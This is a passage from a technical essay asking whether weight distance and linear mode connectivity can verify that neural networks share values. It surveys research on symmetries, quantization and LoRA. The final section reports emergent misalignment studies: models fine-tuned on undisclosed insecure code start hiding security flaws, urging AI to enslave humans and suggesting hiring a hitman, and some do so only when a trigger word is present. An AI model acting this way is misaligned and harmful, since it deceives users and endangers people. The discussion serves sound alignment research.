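Another reply to complaints about weight distance is that they come from changing the coordinates without changing the rule for computing lengths. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, study what happens when the same parameter space gets new coordinates. Suppose someone records the toy network's last weight in hundredths, so that −1 becomes −100 and −0.6 becomes −60. The change now looks like 40 instead of 0.4. But the rule for computing lengths has to change with the units, so a squared difference in this weight counts only 1/10,000 as much, and the distance is 0.4 again.

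In general, a matrix G defines lengths, so that a small step v has squared length vᵀGv. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, changing coordinates turns v into Jv and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, which leaves the squared length unchanged. In ordinary Euclidean distance, G is the identity matrix, so people tend to leave it out of the notation and then forget to transform it. Kristiadi and colleagues show that keeping track of G removes apparent inconsistencies in measures of how flat a minimum is, in the path of gradient descent and in the peaks of probability densities.

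This is a good answer to the objection that weight distance depends on arbitrary units. It does not help with symmetries, which Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. The two problems are easy to confuse, partly because Kim and others also describe weight changes that preserve the function as changes of coordinates. A change of coordinates relabels every point without moving it. The toy network and its swapped copy are different points, so they have different labels in any coordinate system, and if the metric transforms correctly, they stay √26 apart.

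Kristiadi and colleagues require G to give every nonzero step a positive length, so no choice of G can make the distance between two networks with different weights zero, even if they behave identically. They reject metrics derived from a network's outputs because these give some steps zero length when the network has more weights than it needs. But a distance between values should give zero length to steps along a symmetry, since those steps change the weights without changing the behaviour.

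## Linear mode connectivity as a test of whether two networks are alike

Two independently trained networks stay far apart even after matching, but the space between them can also help show whether they are alike. One can measure how well blended networks perform at points along the straight line between the two weight vectors. If performance holds up along the whole line, the two networks are linearly mode connected, where a mode is a trained network with low loss. Researchers say that such networks lie in the same basin, and there is some evidence that they solve their task in the same way.

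### The loss barrier

The loss is the number that training lowers. For classifiers and language models it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over a dataset. If L(θ) is the loss at weights θ, the loss barrier between a and b is

B(a,b) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λa + (1 − λ)b) − [λL(a) + (1 − λ)L(b)] }.

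The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one network to the other, and the barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds this value along the path. Two networks count as linearly mode connected when their losses are about equal and the barrier is about zero.

To measure a barrier, researchers blend the two networks' weights at evenly spaced values of λ and run each blend on test data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used steps of 0.1 and 512 examples, while *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) used 25 values of λ. Unlike weight distance, a barrier therefore requires data and many runs of the network to measure.

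Without matching, the test can find a barrier between networks that compute the same function and no barrier between networks that behave differently. Suppose the toy network should output −1 at x = 1, and the loss is the squared error there. The network (1, 2, 3, −1) and its swapped copy (3, −1, 1, 2) both have zero loss. The network halfway between them, (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5), outputs 2, so the barrier is 3² = 9 even though the two endpoints compute the same function. The altered network, which approves everything that the original refuses, differs from it only in the last weight. The output therefore changes linearly along the path between them, the squared error never rises above a straight line between the endpoint losses, and the barrier is zero. If the training inputs are all at or below zero, the two networks also have equal loss, and they pass as linearly mode connected.

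### Connected in sequence, but not directly

The barrier is symmetric, but it violates the triangle inequality, so it is not even a pseudometric. Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input by x and then by y. If the only training input is 4 and the correct output is 0, the squared error is

L(x, y) = 16x²y².

The networks at (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) all compute the same function and have zero loss. The loss stays zero on the straight lines from the first to the second and from the second to the third, so the barrier on each is zero. But on the straight line from the first to the third, the loss at the midpoint (½, ½) is 16 × ¼ × ¼ = 1, so the barrier is 1.

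In a chain of AI systems, each generation could be linearly connected to its predecessor even though there is a large barrier between the first and the last. Testing only consecutive generations would miss that barrier.

Allowing curved paths would solve this problem, because two low-loss curves can be joined end to end, but it would also connect nearly all trained networks. A connectivity test that can tell networks apart therefore has to use straight lines. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) derives from earlier theorems that, with enough spare parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two networks that fit the training data, even if they rely on entirely different features of the input. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantial barrier on the straight line between small GPT-2 language models,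 but also curved low-loss paths, including paths between models trained with different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates). It also constructs a narrow two-layer network in which two optimisers reach solutions that no low-loss path connects. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images to captions.

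### Shared training, matching and width

According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the field, straight low-loss paths usually appear in one of two settings. The first is shared early training. Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 that copies of a network trained separately after a shared early checkpoint can end up linearly connected. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model are a natural example.

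The second setting is matching. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if two networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's neurons brings the barrier close to zero with high probability. On this view, separate training runs mostly end in the same basin, with their neurons in a different order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) supported the conjecture with practical matching algorithms, but only for very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the method needed standard image classifiers widened to 32 times their normal width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. According to Kiss and colleagues, the original result also depended on a particular kind of normalisation, a restriction that later work removed.

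The match that gives the smallest distance does not always give the lowest barrier. With balanced weights, the toy network and its equivalent with products 102 and −103 are 17 apart and have a barrier of 1.3. Rewriting both with input weights of 1 puts them 141 apart, but the barrier is zero because only the output weights differ and their changes cancel at every point on the line between the networks.

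### Low barriers in transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough to remove the loss barrier between two transformers. Theus and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and measured the barrier in test loss with no matching, with matching based only on weights, and with transformations trained to lower the blended network's loss.

| Networks and data | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
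|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 4.35 in a language model means that the worst blend gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about 1/77 of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives about two-thirds. Rotating the residual stream was essential. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings instead, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The trained rotation differed only modestly from the one weight matching had found, so a fairly small matching error can account for a visible barrier.

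Learned matching doesn't change what either network computes, so a barrier of zero proves that some equivalent version of one network is linearly connected to the other. A high barrier proves much less, since the search may have failed to find such a version. When the search for the vision transformers started from weight matching, the barrier vanished within one or two passes through the data, but without that start some barrier remained after 15 passes. The language models' remaining barrier of 0.41 could reflect either a real difference or an imperfect match. These models also have only six layers, far fewer than current ones.

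### Wide networks connect without any matching

A result on width weakens the link between connectivity and similarity. Ito and colleagues widened image classifiers by a factor of 16 or 32 and averaged the weights of independently trained pairs without first matching their neurons. The barrier at the midpoint was 0.013 for a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.066 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.087 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Weight matching raised both CIFAR-10 barriers to about 0.17 to 0.18. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging reduced accuracy only slightly.

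The explanation is that two wide networks can sit side by side inside their average. In each layer, the trained weights use relatively few directions, and one network's weights hardly respond to the other's internal signals. The output of layer ℓ in the blend is then approximately

λ^ℓ × (first network's output) + (1 − λ)^ℓ × (second network's output).

At the midpoint between two five-layer networks, each output is multiplied by 1/32. The blended network ranks the answers as a vote of the two networks would, so its accuracy stays high, but its scores are so small that the probabilities become nearly equal and the raw loss rises. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before computing the barriers above. With weaker weight decay, the weights spanned more directions and the linear connectivity disappeared.

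This suggests how very different networks could be connected. Suppose one wide classifier recognises objects by shape and another by background, and both are right on the training data. A vote between them is then right on that data too, so the barrier could be near zero even though the two would disagree on a photo of a cow on a beach. Ito and colleagues did not test such a pair, but their mechanism does not require the two networks to use the same features.

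### Barriers that remain when exact symmetries are gone

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that separately trained networks can have barriers between them even when their architecture has no symmetries. In the networks studied, some of each neuron's incoming weights were frozen during training, in positions that differed from neuron to neuron, so swapping two neurons generally changed the function. When the frozen weights were zero, the barriers were high, and matching neurons still lowered them about as much as in ordinary networks.

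Real data vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, so a neuron that receives no input from one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons can therefore still trade roles with almost no effect on the network's outputs on real data. Large frozen weights can prevent this by making each neuron much better suited to one role than to others, and many networks with such weights were linearly connected without first matching their neurons. But the method worked poorly when the data varied in very few directions. In a synthetic test with 64 hidden neurons, accuracy at the midpoint between two networks fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 directions, 15.7 points with 8 directions and 6.1 with 32.

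A barrier that remains after matching over exact symmetries can therefore still come from approximate symmetries, so by itself it does not show whether the networks work differently.

The barrier also doesn't measure what happens away from the worst point on the line. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 classifiers at 16 times normal width and matched them in pairs. Moving a tenth of the way towards the matched partner raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.18 points on average. The same move towards an unmatched partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and an equally long step in a random direction barely changed it. The gain is tiny, but it shows that the direction towards another trained network affects accuracy in a way that neither distance nor the barrier measures.

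### Text classifiers that generalise differently

The best evidence that connectivity tracks something like strategy comes from Juneja and colleagues. They compared 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, each fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

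A classifier can do well on MNLI by judging that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only the first sentence's words. This crude rule would accept "the cat scared the dog" as following from "the dog scared the cat". A separate test set, HANS, contains pairs on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the convexity gap, their term for the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Like the barrier, the convexity gap is not a metric, because its values in the example with loss 16x²y² are also 0, 0 and 1. The classifiers still fell into two clusters, with low gaps inside each and high gaps between them. The researchers repeated the procedure on QQP, where the task is to recognise duplicate questions, and on CoLA, where it is to recognise ungrammatical sentences. The table gives each cluster's average score on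 the ordinary test and on a harder diagnostic test, with the larger cluster first.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4% / 83.9% | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 100 | 0.879 / 0.872 | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation with correct labels) | 48 | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.576 |

The two clusters of MNLI models differ by only half a point on the ordinary test, but one is three times as accurate as the other on the diagnostic test. The clusters also appeared when the gaps were calculated from training loss alone, so the method found a difference in generalisation without using any example on which the models generalise differently. During QQP training, models deep inside a cluster moved further into it, and only those near the border tended to switch clusters.

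The other two tasks give weaker support. Relative to the spread within each cluster, the QQP clusters differ more clearly on the ordinary test than on the diagnostic one, so they may partly reflect general model quality. On CoLA, the second cluster contains only one model.

In an appendix, Juneja and colleagues report that Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned models produced clusters much like those from the convexity gap, and also predicted performance on the diagnostic tests. They raise the possibility that distance, not the barrier, is the property most closely tied to strategy. Distance worked well here, but the conditions were favourable. All the models started from the same weights and moved a short way, so each weight kept roughly the same role. When the researchers tried to match neurons between models, the best match they found left the neurons in their original order.

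The pattern does not hold for every pretrained model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions showed no clear clusters on MNLI, although some barriers were as large as those among the clustered BERT models. Training BERT's final layer first and the rest afterwards also removed most of the clustering. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), two copies of the language model T5, fine-tuned on MNLI with the data in different orders, connected so well that some blends performed better than either copy. The pretrained model and the training recipe, as well as the task, therefore affect whether barriers appear and whether they separate models by strategy.

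### A conjecture about mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For instance, a classifier that relies on shape and one that relies on background are dissimilar, because replacing the background hurts only the second one's performance. They conjecture that if two networks fit the same data but cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

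To test it in larger networks, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 photos, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, and networks trained without it used the photo itself. They found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. They then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on photos without boxes. At low learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when one was present. At high learning rates, a barrier appeared between the two and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

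They also built a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. One penalty raises the loss along the line between the fine-tuned network and the original, and another makes the internal signals similar for photos with and without boxes. The starting networks had seen boxes in 60% of their training photos, and 2,500 clean photos were available for fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 98.4% with the correct box and 23.6% with the box in a random place. After the new method, it was 71.5% and 73.4%. This fits the conjecture, but the second penalty is designed to reduce reliance on the box directly, and both penalties were needed for good results.

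Lubana and colleagues count the text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues as support for the conjecture from another kind of data, but later work challenges its clause about symmetries. The experiments with boxes accounted only for reordering, on the grounds that other symmetries were unlikely to matter much for networks found by ordinary training. In the vision transformers of Theus and colleagues, other symmetries mattered a great deal, and the matching method that Lubana and colleagues used, which compares neurons by their activity, removed only a quarter of the barrier on CIFAR-10. The networks of Bürgin and colleagues had high barriers even with the exact reordering symmetries gone, and the success of matching suggests that the networks had learned similar features in different places. If so, the conjecture also needs to cover approximate symmetries, and it is hard to tell when a search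 has ruled them all out.

The larger problem for anyone who wants to verify a system's values is that the conjecture would only allow them to infer a difference from a barrier. Developers would like to infer that two networks are alike because there is no barrier between them, but Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that dissimilar networks may be linearly connected. This is easy to prove for linear models, because if two sets of weights both fit the training data exactly, every blend of them does too, even if they rely on different features.

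### From connectivity to values

A barrier depends on the loss and dataset used to measure it, and a loss computed on familiar data may miss what a system would do in untested situations. Juneja and colleagues found that the same pairs of classifiers were connected or separated depending on the path and the test data. On straight lines between a classifier that used the crude rule and one that generalised better, the loss on MNLI rose to a peak but the loss on HANS did not. On curved paths where the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, the HANS loss peaked instead.

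The ordinary loss can be replaced with an evaluation of values, such as the rate at which a model helps with requests it should refuse. If both endpoints and every blend between them score well, good conduct on that evaluation extends across the line, which is useful to know before averaging the two models. If the endpoints score well but the blends score badly, the region of good conduct has a gap. The barrier doesn't measure how much the endpoints differ in either case, because its formula subtracts their scores. For example, a model that always refuses and one that always complies have a barrier of zero if compliance rises evenly between them.

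When behaviour flips suddenly, the size of the barrier also depends on which behaviour counts as the loss. The flip comes five-sixths of the way along the line from the toy system that refuses every positive x to the altered one that approves them all. The barrier is therefore 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, if the loss is the share of requests approved, but 5/6, or about 0.83, if it is the share refused. The definition of linear mode connectivity avoids such cases by requiring roughly equal losses at the two ends. For values, though, the developer would learn most of what they wanted to know just by checking that requirement, which takes no interpolation.

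It is unclear whether anyone has measured a barrier on an evaluation designed to reveal values in this sense. The closest work uses rewards, the scores that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different rewards and then averaged their weights. The copies remained linearly connected across several tasks, including training the language model LLaMA on human feedback, and changing the proportions of the average traded one reward off against another. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to models that generate motion, with one expert trained on a reward for adversarial scenarios and the other on a reward for realistic ones. It argues that the two experts are probably in one basin because they share an origin. It also proves that if the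 rewards are concave there, a blend scores at least the weighted average of the two experts' scores, which means the barrier is zero when the loss is the negative reward.

In both cases the developers deliberately gave the models different objectives, and the method works because the models are connected anyway. Two models can therefore differ by design in what they pursue and still have a low barrier between them, even on a measure of what they were trained to pursue.

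## Weight differences that leave behaviour nearly unchanged

Exact symmetries are enough to make the lower constant m zero. A developer could try to remove them by balancing and matching the networks before measuring distance. Much of the remaining distance can still lie in directions that are not exact symmetries but hardly affect the output, so it may not track behaviour.

### Directions that barely affect the output

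When the entries of a weight matrix change at random, their effects on the layer's output mostly cancel. In a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a random change typically moves the output only 1/64 as far as a fully coordinated change of the same Euclidean length can.

A change to a layer's weight matrix W can also leave behaviour unchanged because it affects only input directions that real data doesn't use. Suppose that on real data the layer's inputs vary in only 500 of the 4,096 possible directions. A change to W that responds only to the other 3,596 has no effect on real data, however large it is, and such changes make up 88% of the dimensions in which W can change. Unlike a symmetry, such a change would alter the output for an input outside the usual 500 directions.

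### Training random or well-chosen weights

An experiment with LoRA shows how much the direction of a change matters in language models. LoRA updates a weight matrix by adding a product BA. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A at random values, started B at zero and trained only 10,000 to 50,000 of B's entries, out of about 20 million in the smallest model. They picked these entries either at random or by their gradients on 50 training examples. One gradient-based rule, the Fisher score, favours entries with a large mean squared gradient. They trained the models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

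The table gives each model's accuracy on a maths test, and the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, random entries | Accuracy, Fisher-chosen entries | KL, random | KL, Fisher-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 42.2% | 0.004 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.2% | 0.012 | 0.240 |
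| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 0.008 | 0.154 |

The weights changed by similar amounts in both cases, but the outputs barely changed when the entries were random. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the probabilities, so the 19- to 71-fold gaps in KL divergence correspond to shifts about four to eight times as large. Sehanobish and Lovering measured the length of B rather than the weight distance, which is the length of BA. This makes little difference here because they drew A's entries so that its rows are nearly at right angles and each about √2 long. BA is therefore about √2 times as long as B, whichever entries they trained.

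Two things explain the result. First, a few weights have far more influence than the rest. The top 0.05% held about 8% to 15% of the total squared gradient, 160 to 300 times as much as a random set of the same size. The effect of a small step scales with the square root of that ratio, so a step of a given length in the top weights can change the training objective about 13 to 17 times as much as one in random weights. Second, the gradients in reinforcement learning pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04, so most weights moved around without building up a useful change. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's steps to roughly the same size, which probably explains why the random weights still moved as far as the top ones.

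Training random entries can still improve a model. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions. Training random entries then raised the smallest model's average on seven benchmarks from 53.0% to 61.6%, almost as much as training Fisher-chosen ones (62.1%). A random set of 10,000 entries contains some combinations that change behaviour. Training can find them when the gradients are consistent, but the length of the update does not show whether it has.

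### Fifty transformers trained on one task

Separately trained networks can differ much more in their weights than the models in the LoRA experiment differ from their starting point, and still give nearly the same answers. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1 from 128 numbers computed from the curve. Elliptic curves are a family of cubic equations, and a curve's rank is a whole number that measures how rich its set of rational solutions is.

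Every pair of models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, and the average agreement was 99.2%. Konda also blended the weights of all 1,225 pairs and measured the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy along the line between the two models. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. Although each model was about 99% accurate, the worst blend of a pair was right only 44% of the time on average. For one pair it was right 11% of the time, so it reversed most of the answers on which both models agreed.

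Konda measured these barriers without first matching neurons, and reports no weight distances. As Konda acknowledges, symmetries could therefore account for most of the barriers. If good matching removed them, the 50 models would be roughly one network written in 50 ways, and the study would add little to the argument from symmetry. If the barriers remained after a thorough search for matches, they could come from approximate symmetries or different internal methods, and the models would be a clearer example of dissimilar weights producing similar behaviour. In either case, exact symmetry cannot fully explain the differences between the models, because every pair disagreed on at least 0.5% of the curves and exact copies would never disagree.

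The agreement is also less surprising than it looks. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right is at least 2α − 1 and at most α. The average accuracy here is about 99.1%, so two typical models must agree on at least 98.2% of the curves, whatever they have learned. The average disagreement of 0.8% implies that they share more than half of their errors, but this may be because some curves are hard for any model of this kind. About 60% of the test curves also had exactly the same input numbers as a curve in the training set.

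The models' internals provide better evidence that they work alike. In all 50, the first layer attended more to the numbers at prime positions, which determine the rest of the sequence. These positions received from about 2 to 50 times as much attention as the others.

### Small disturbances early in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how small a difference in weights is enough to make two training runs end in different places in parameter space. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly disturbed the copy's weights. They then trained both versions on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Without a disturbance, the two runs ended with identical weights.

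At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the network's initial weight scale reliably produced a large loss barrier between the final networks, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same disturbances had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. Halfway through, only a disturbance of about 10% still produced a barrier. Sensitivity therefore falls steeply at first and keeps falling, with no single point at which divergence stops.

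Matching neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues also compared the signals in the networks' last hidden layers, using a measure that ignores rotations and the order of neurons. The signals differed more after earlier and larger disturbances, and between networks with higher barriers. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned different functions, although they cannot rule out that a better matching method would lower the barriers. Approximate symmetries could also cause these barriers, as Bürgin and colleagues found for some barriers.

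These networks all had test accuracies between 88% and 90%, but nobody has shown that they behave almost identically. Under the bound from Rababah and colleagues, two networks with 89% accuracy could both be right on as few as 78% of the images, so they could give different answers on as many as 22%.

Fine-tuning showed more clearly that networks can be far apart with almost no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues took a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and fine-tuned pairs of copies on CIFAR-10. With late pretraining checkpoints and disturbances of up to 1%, the copies ended 38 to 41 apart in Euclidean distance, with barriers of 0.00. In one comparison, a disturbance 1,000 times larger increased the final distance by only about 2.5%. Pairs fine-tuned from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 ended 59 to 71 apart, with barriers of at most 0.01. In fine-tuned language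 models, distance and barrier showed little or no correlation.

Training from scratch drove apart networks that initially differed in one weight. If each new system were trained this way, the process would not be a contraction in weight distance, even if all the systems behaved alike. This is a problem for the argument that errors shrink from one generation to the next.

### Rounding the weights

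Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits tests the same idea without further training. With b bits, a weight can take 2ᵇ values. If these are evenly spaced over a range R, neighbouring values are R/(2ᵇ − 1) apart, and the rounding error is typically that gap divided by √12. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, round weights in groups of 128, each with its own range. If the weights in a group follow a bell curve, the range is about 5.2 standard deviations. The relative weight distance between the original and the rounded model is then about 10% at 4 bits, 5% at 5 bits and 2.4% at 6 bits. These are rough estimates, and the real errors are probably somewhat larger, because the method rounds weights to preserve the model's outputs, not always to the nearest value.

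Language models work well after such changes. Qwen3-8B kept 97.6% of its average benchmark score when its weights were rounded to about 4 bits. The edit that reversed all the toy network's decisions on positive inputs also moved the weights by about 10%. Rounding errors are nearly random and spread over billions of weights, so most of their effects cancel, whereas the toy edit changed the one weight with the most influence on the output.

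Helcig and colleagues then used different numbers of bits in different layers. With an average of 5.70 bits, the quantized Qwen3-8B's most likely next token matched the original's at 98.1% of 6,531 positions. The differences were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation. But if they occurred independently, a 100-token answer would have only about a 15% chance of matching the original word for word.

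Benchmark scores are much less sensitive to rounding. A 4.72-bit version averaged 100.3% of the original model's score, compared with 99.3% for the 5.70-bit version. But the 4.72-bit version also wrote 2.2% more reasoning text on a set of maths problems, and the 5.70-bit version showed no such increase. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, one 4-bit method preserved 99.9% of the benchmark average, but the next-token probabilities of the original and rounded models overlapped by only 95.4%.

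### Rounding away what fine-tuning added

A rounding error can be larger than an entire fine-tuning update. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model DeepSeek-V3 to hold conversations in a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to 8 bits. In their simplified example, fine-tuning moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest whole number moves it back to 5.0, so a small error erases the whole update.

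After standard rounding, the cosine similarity between the original update and what remained of it, including the rounding error, was 0.239. If the rounding error was at right angles to the update, it was about four times as long as the update. Yu and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 2 on the new style and on general ability. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.215 on style and 1.501 on general ability.

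| Version of the fine-tuned model | Distance from the unrounded weights | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 0 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Rounded to minimise weight error | 28,634 | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Standard rounding | 48,641 | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Rounded to keep the direction of each weight's update | 66,939 | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Among the rounded versions, the greater the weight distance, the more of the new style was preserved. The closest version lost almost all of it, and the furthest kept all of it. The pattern held in every setting that Yu and colleagues tried for the two special methods. Six runs that minimised weight error had style scores between 0.260 and 0.642, while six that preserved the direction of each weight's update had larger weight distances but style scores between 1.505 and 1.761.

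The effect may be unusually strong here because DeepSeek released the original model in an 8-bit format, so the nearest rounded value was often the weight from before fine-tuning. Still, rounding barely changed general ability, while the standard method removed about 40% of what fine-tuning had added to the style score. Tests of general ability alone would have missed that loss.

### When only the test scores agree

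Conversational style is very different from values, but the experiment supports an objection to most of the evidence in this section. Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores may still have different values, because the benchmark may not test the dispositions that differ.

The objection doesn't apply to networks related by an exact symmetry. Apart from tiny rounding errors, their outputs are provably the same even on untested inputs, so they have the same values in any sense that depends on what they would do.

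The other comparisons are weaker evidence because they use small samples. The KL divergences for LoRA come from the text of 100 maths problems, and the 98.1% agreement after rounding comes from 15 prompts. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't compare outputs directly and the models may get different questions right. Rababah and colleagues rounded four language models to between 8 and 2 bits and found that the set of correct answers usually changed, even when accuracy was preserved.

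These experiments show that weight distance can greatly overstate differences in tested behaviour. They do not show that the networks have similar values, and more tests of the same kind would not either. In the layer whose usual inputs vary in only 500 directions, a weight change that no ordinary test detects could completely alter the response to an unusual situation.

In principle, a Lipschitz bound can guarantee a limit on how far rounding moves the outputs for all inputs of bounded size. But for the 30-layer network with a constant of 5 × 10¹⁷, the bound guarantees that no output moves by more than 0.01 only if every rounding error is below 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

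## Small fine-tuning updates that change values sharply

Weight distance can also mislead when a small change in parameters changes a system's values a great deal. The upper constant M is then large, and a bound that relies on it is of little use. The usual evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave in areas the data never touched. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) studied it in more models and with more kinds of data.

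### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In one example, the request is for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets every user of the computer overwrite the copy. The model rarely wrote insecure code before training, but afterward it did so for more than 80% of similar requests.

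The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the fine-tuning and about 20% afterwards. Some called for AI to enslave humans, and one advised a user tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The misalignment rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

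Models trained on secure code did not turn malicious in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but stayed benign on ordinary questions, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Hiding a flaw from someone who wants working code suggests a malicious assistant in a way that supplying one on request does not.

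Besides giving hostile answers to the eight questions, the insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls on a benchmark of common falsehoods and on another that counts ethical violations. Some models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger word.

### Three meanings of a small update

Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is very little training for a large language model, but that doesn't guarantee a small update as measured by M, which depends only on how far the weights move from where they started. An update can also be called small because training adjusts few parameters or because the change to each weight matrix has low rank, but an update with both properties can still move the weights far.

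LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by a scaling factor before adding it to the original weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256, following earlier work on emergent misalignment. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter consists of two vectors with 4,096 entries each. If every entry is 0.01, each vector has length 0.64 and their product has length 0.41, which the scaling factor raises to 105. The table compares this with two other made-up changes to the same matrix.

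| Change | Trained numbers | Rank | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| The rank-1 adapter above | 8,192 | 1 | 105 |
| Every weight moves by 0.0001, with random signs | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 0.41 |

The rank-1 adapter has 1/2,048 as many trained numbers as the last change, but it moves the weights 256 times as far. Emergent misalignment from a rank-1 adapter therefore shows that a change with few trained numbers can have broad effects, but it does not show that a small move in parameter space can.

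Few measurements exist of how far these updates move a model's weights. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far they moved. Rao and colleagues track how the vectors in their adapters change direction during training, but don't report the length of the whole update. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), the most detailed comparison of fine-tuning methods, reports how far the model's activations moved but not how far its weights did.

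### Lower rank, more misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples, with LoRA at four ranks and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight directly. They asked the same eight questions and sampled 800 answers per model. Unlike Betley and colleagues, they counted misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

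| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
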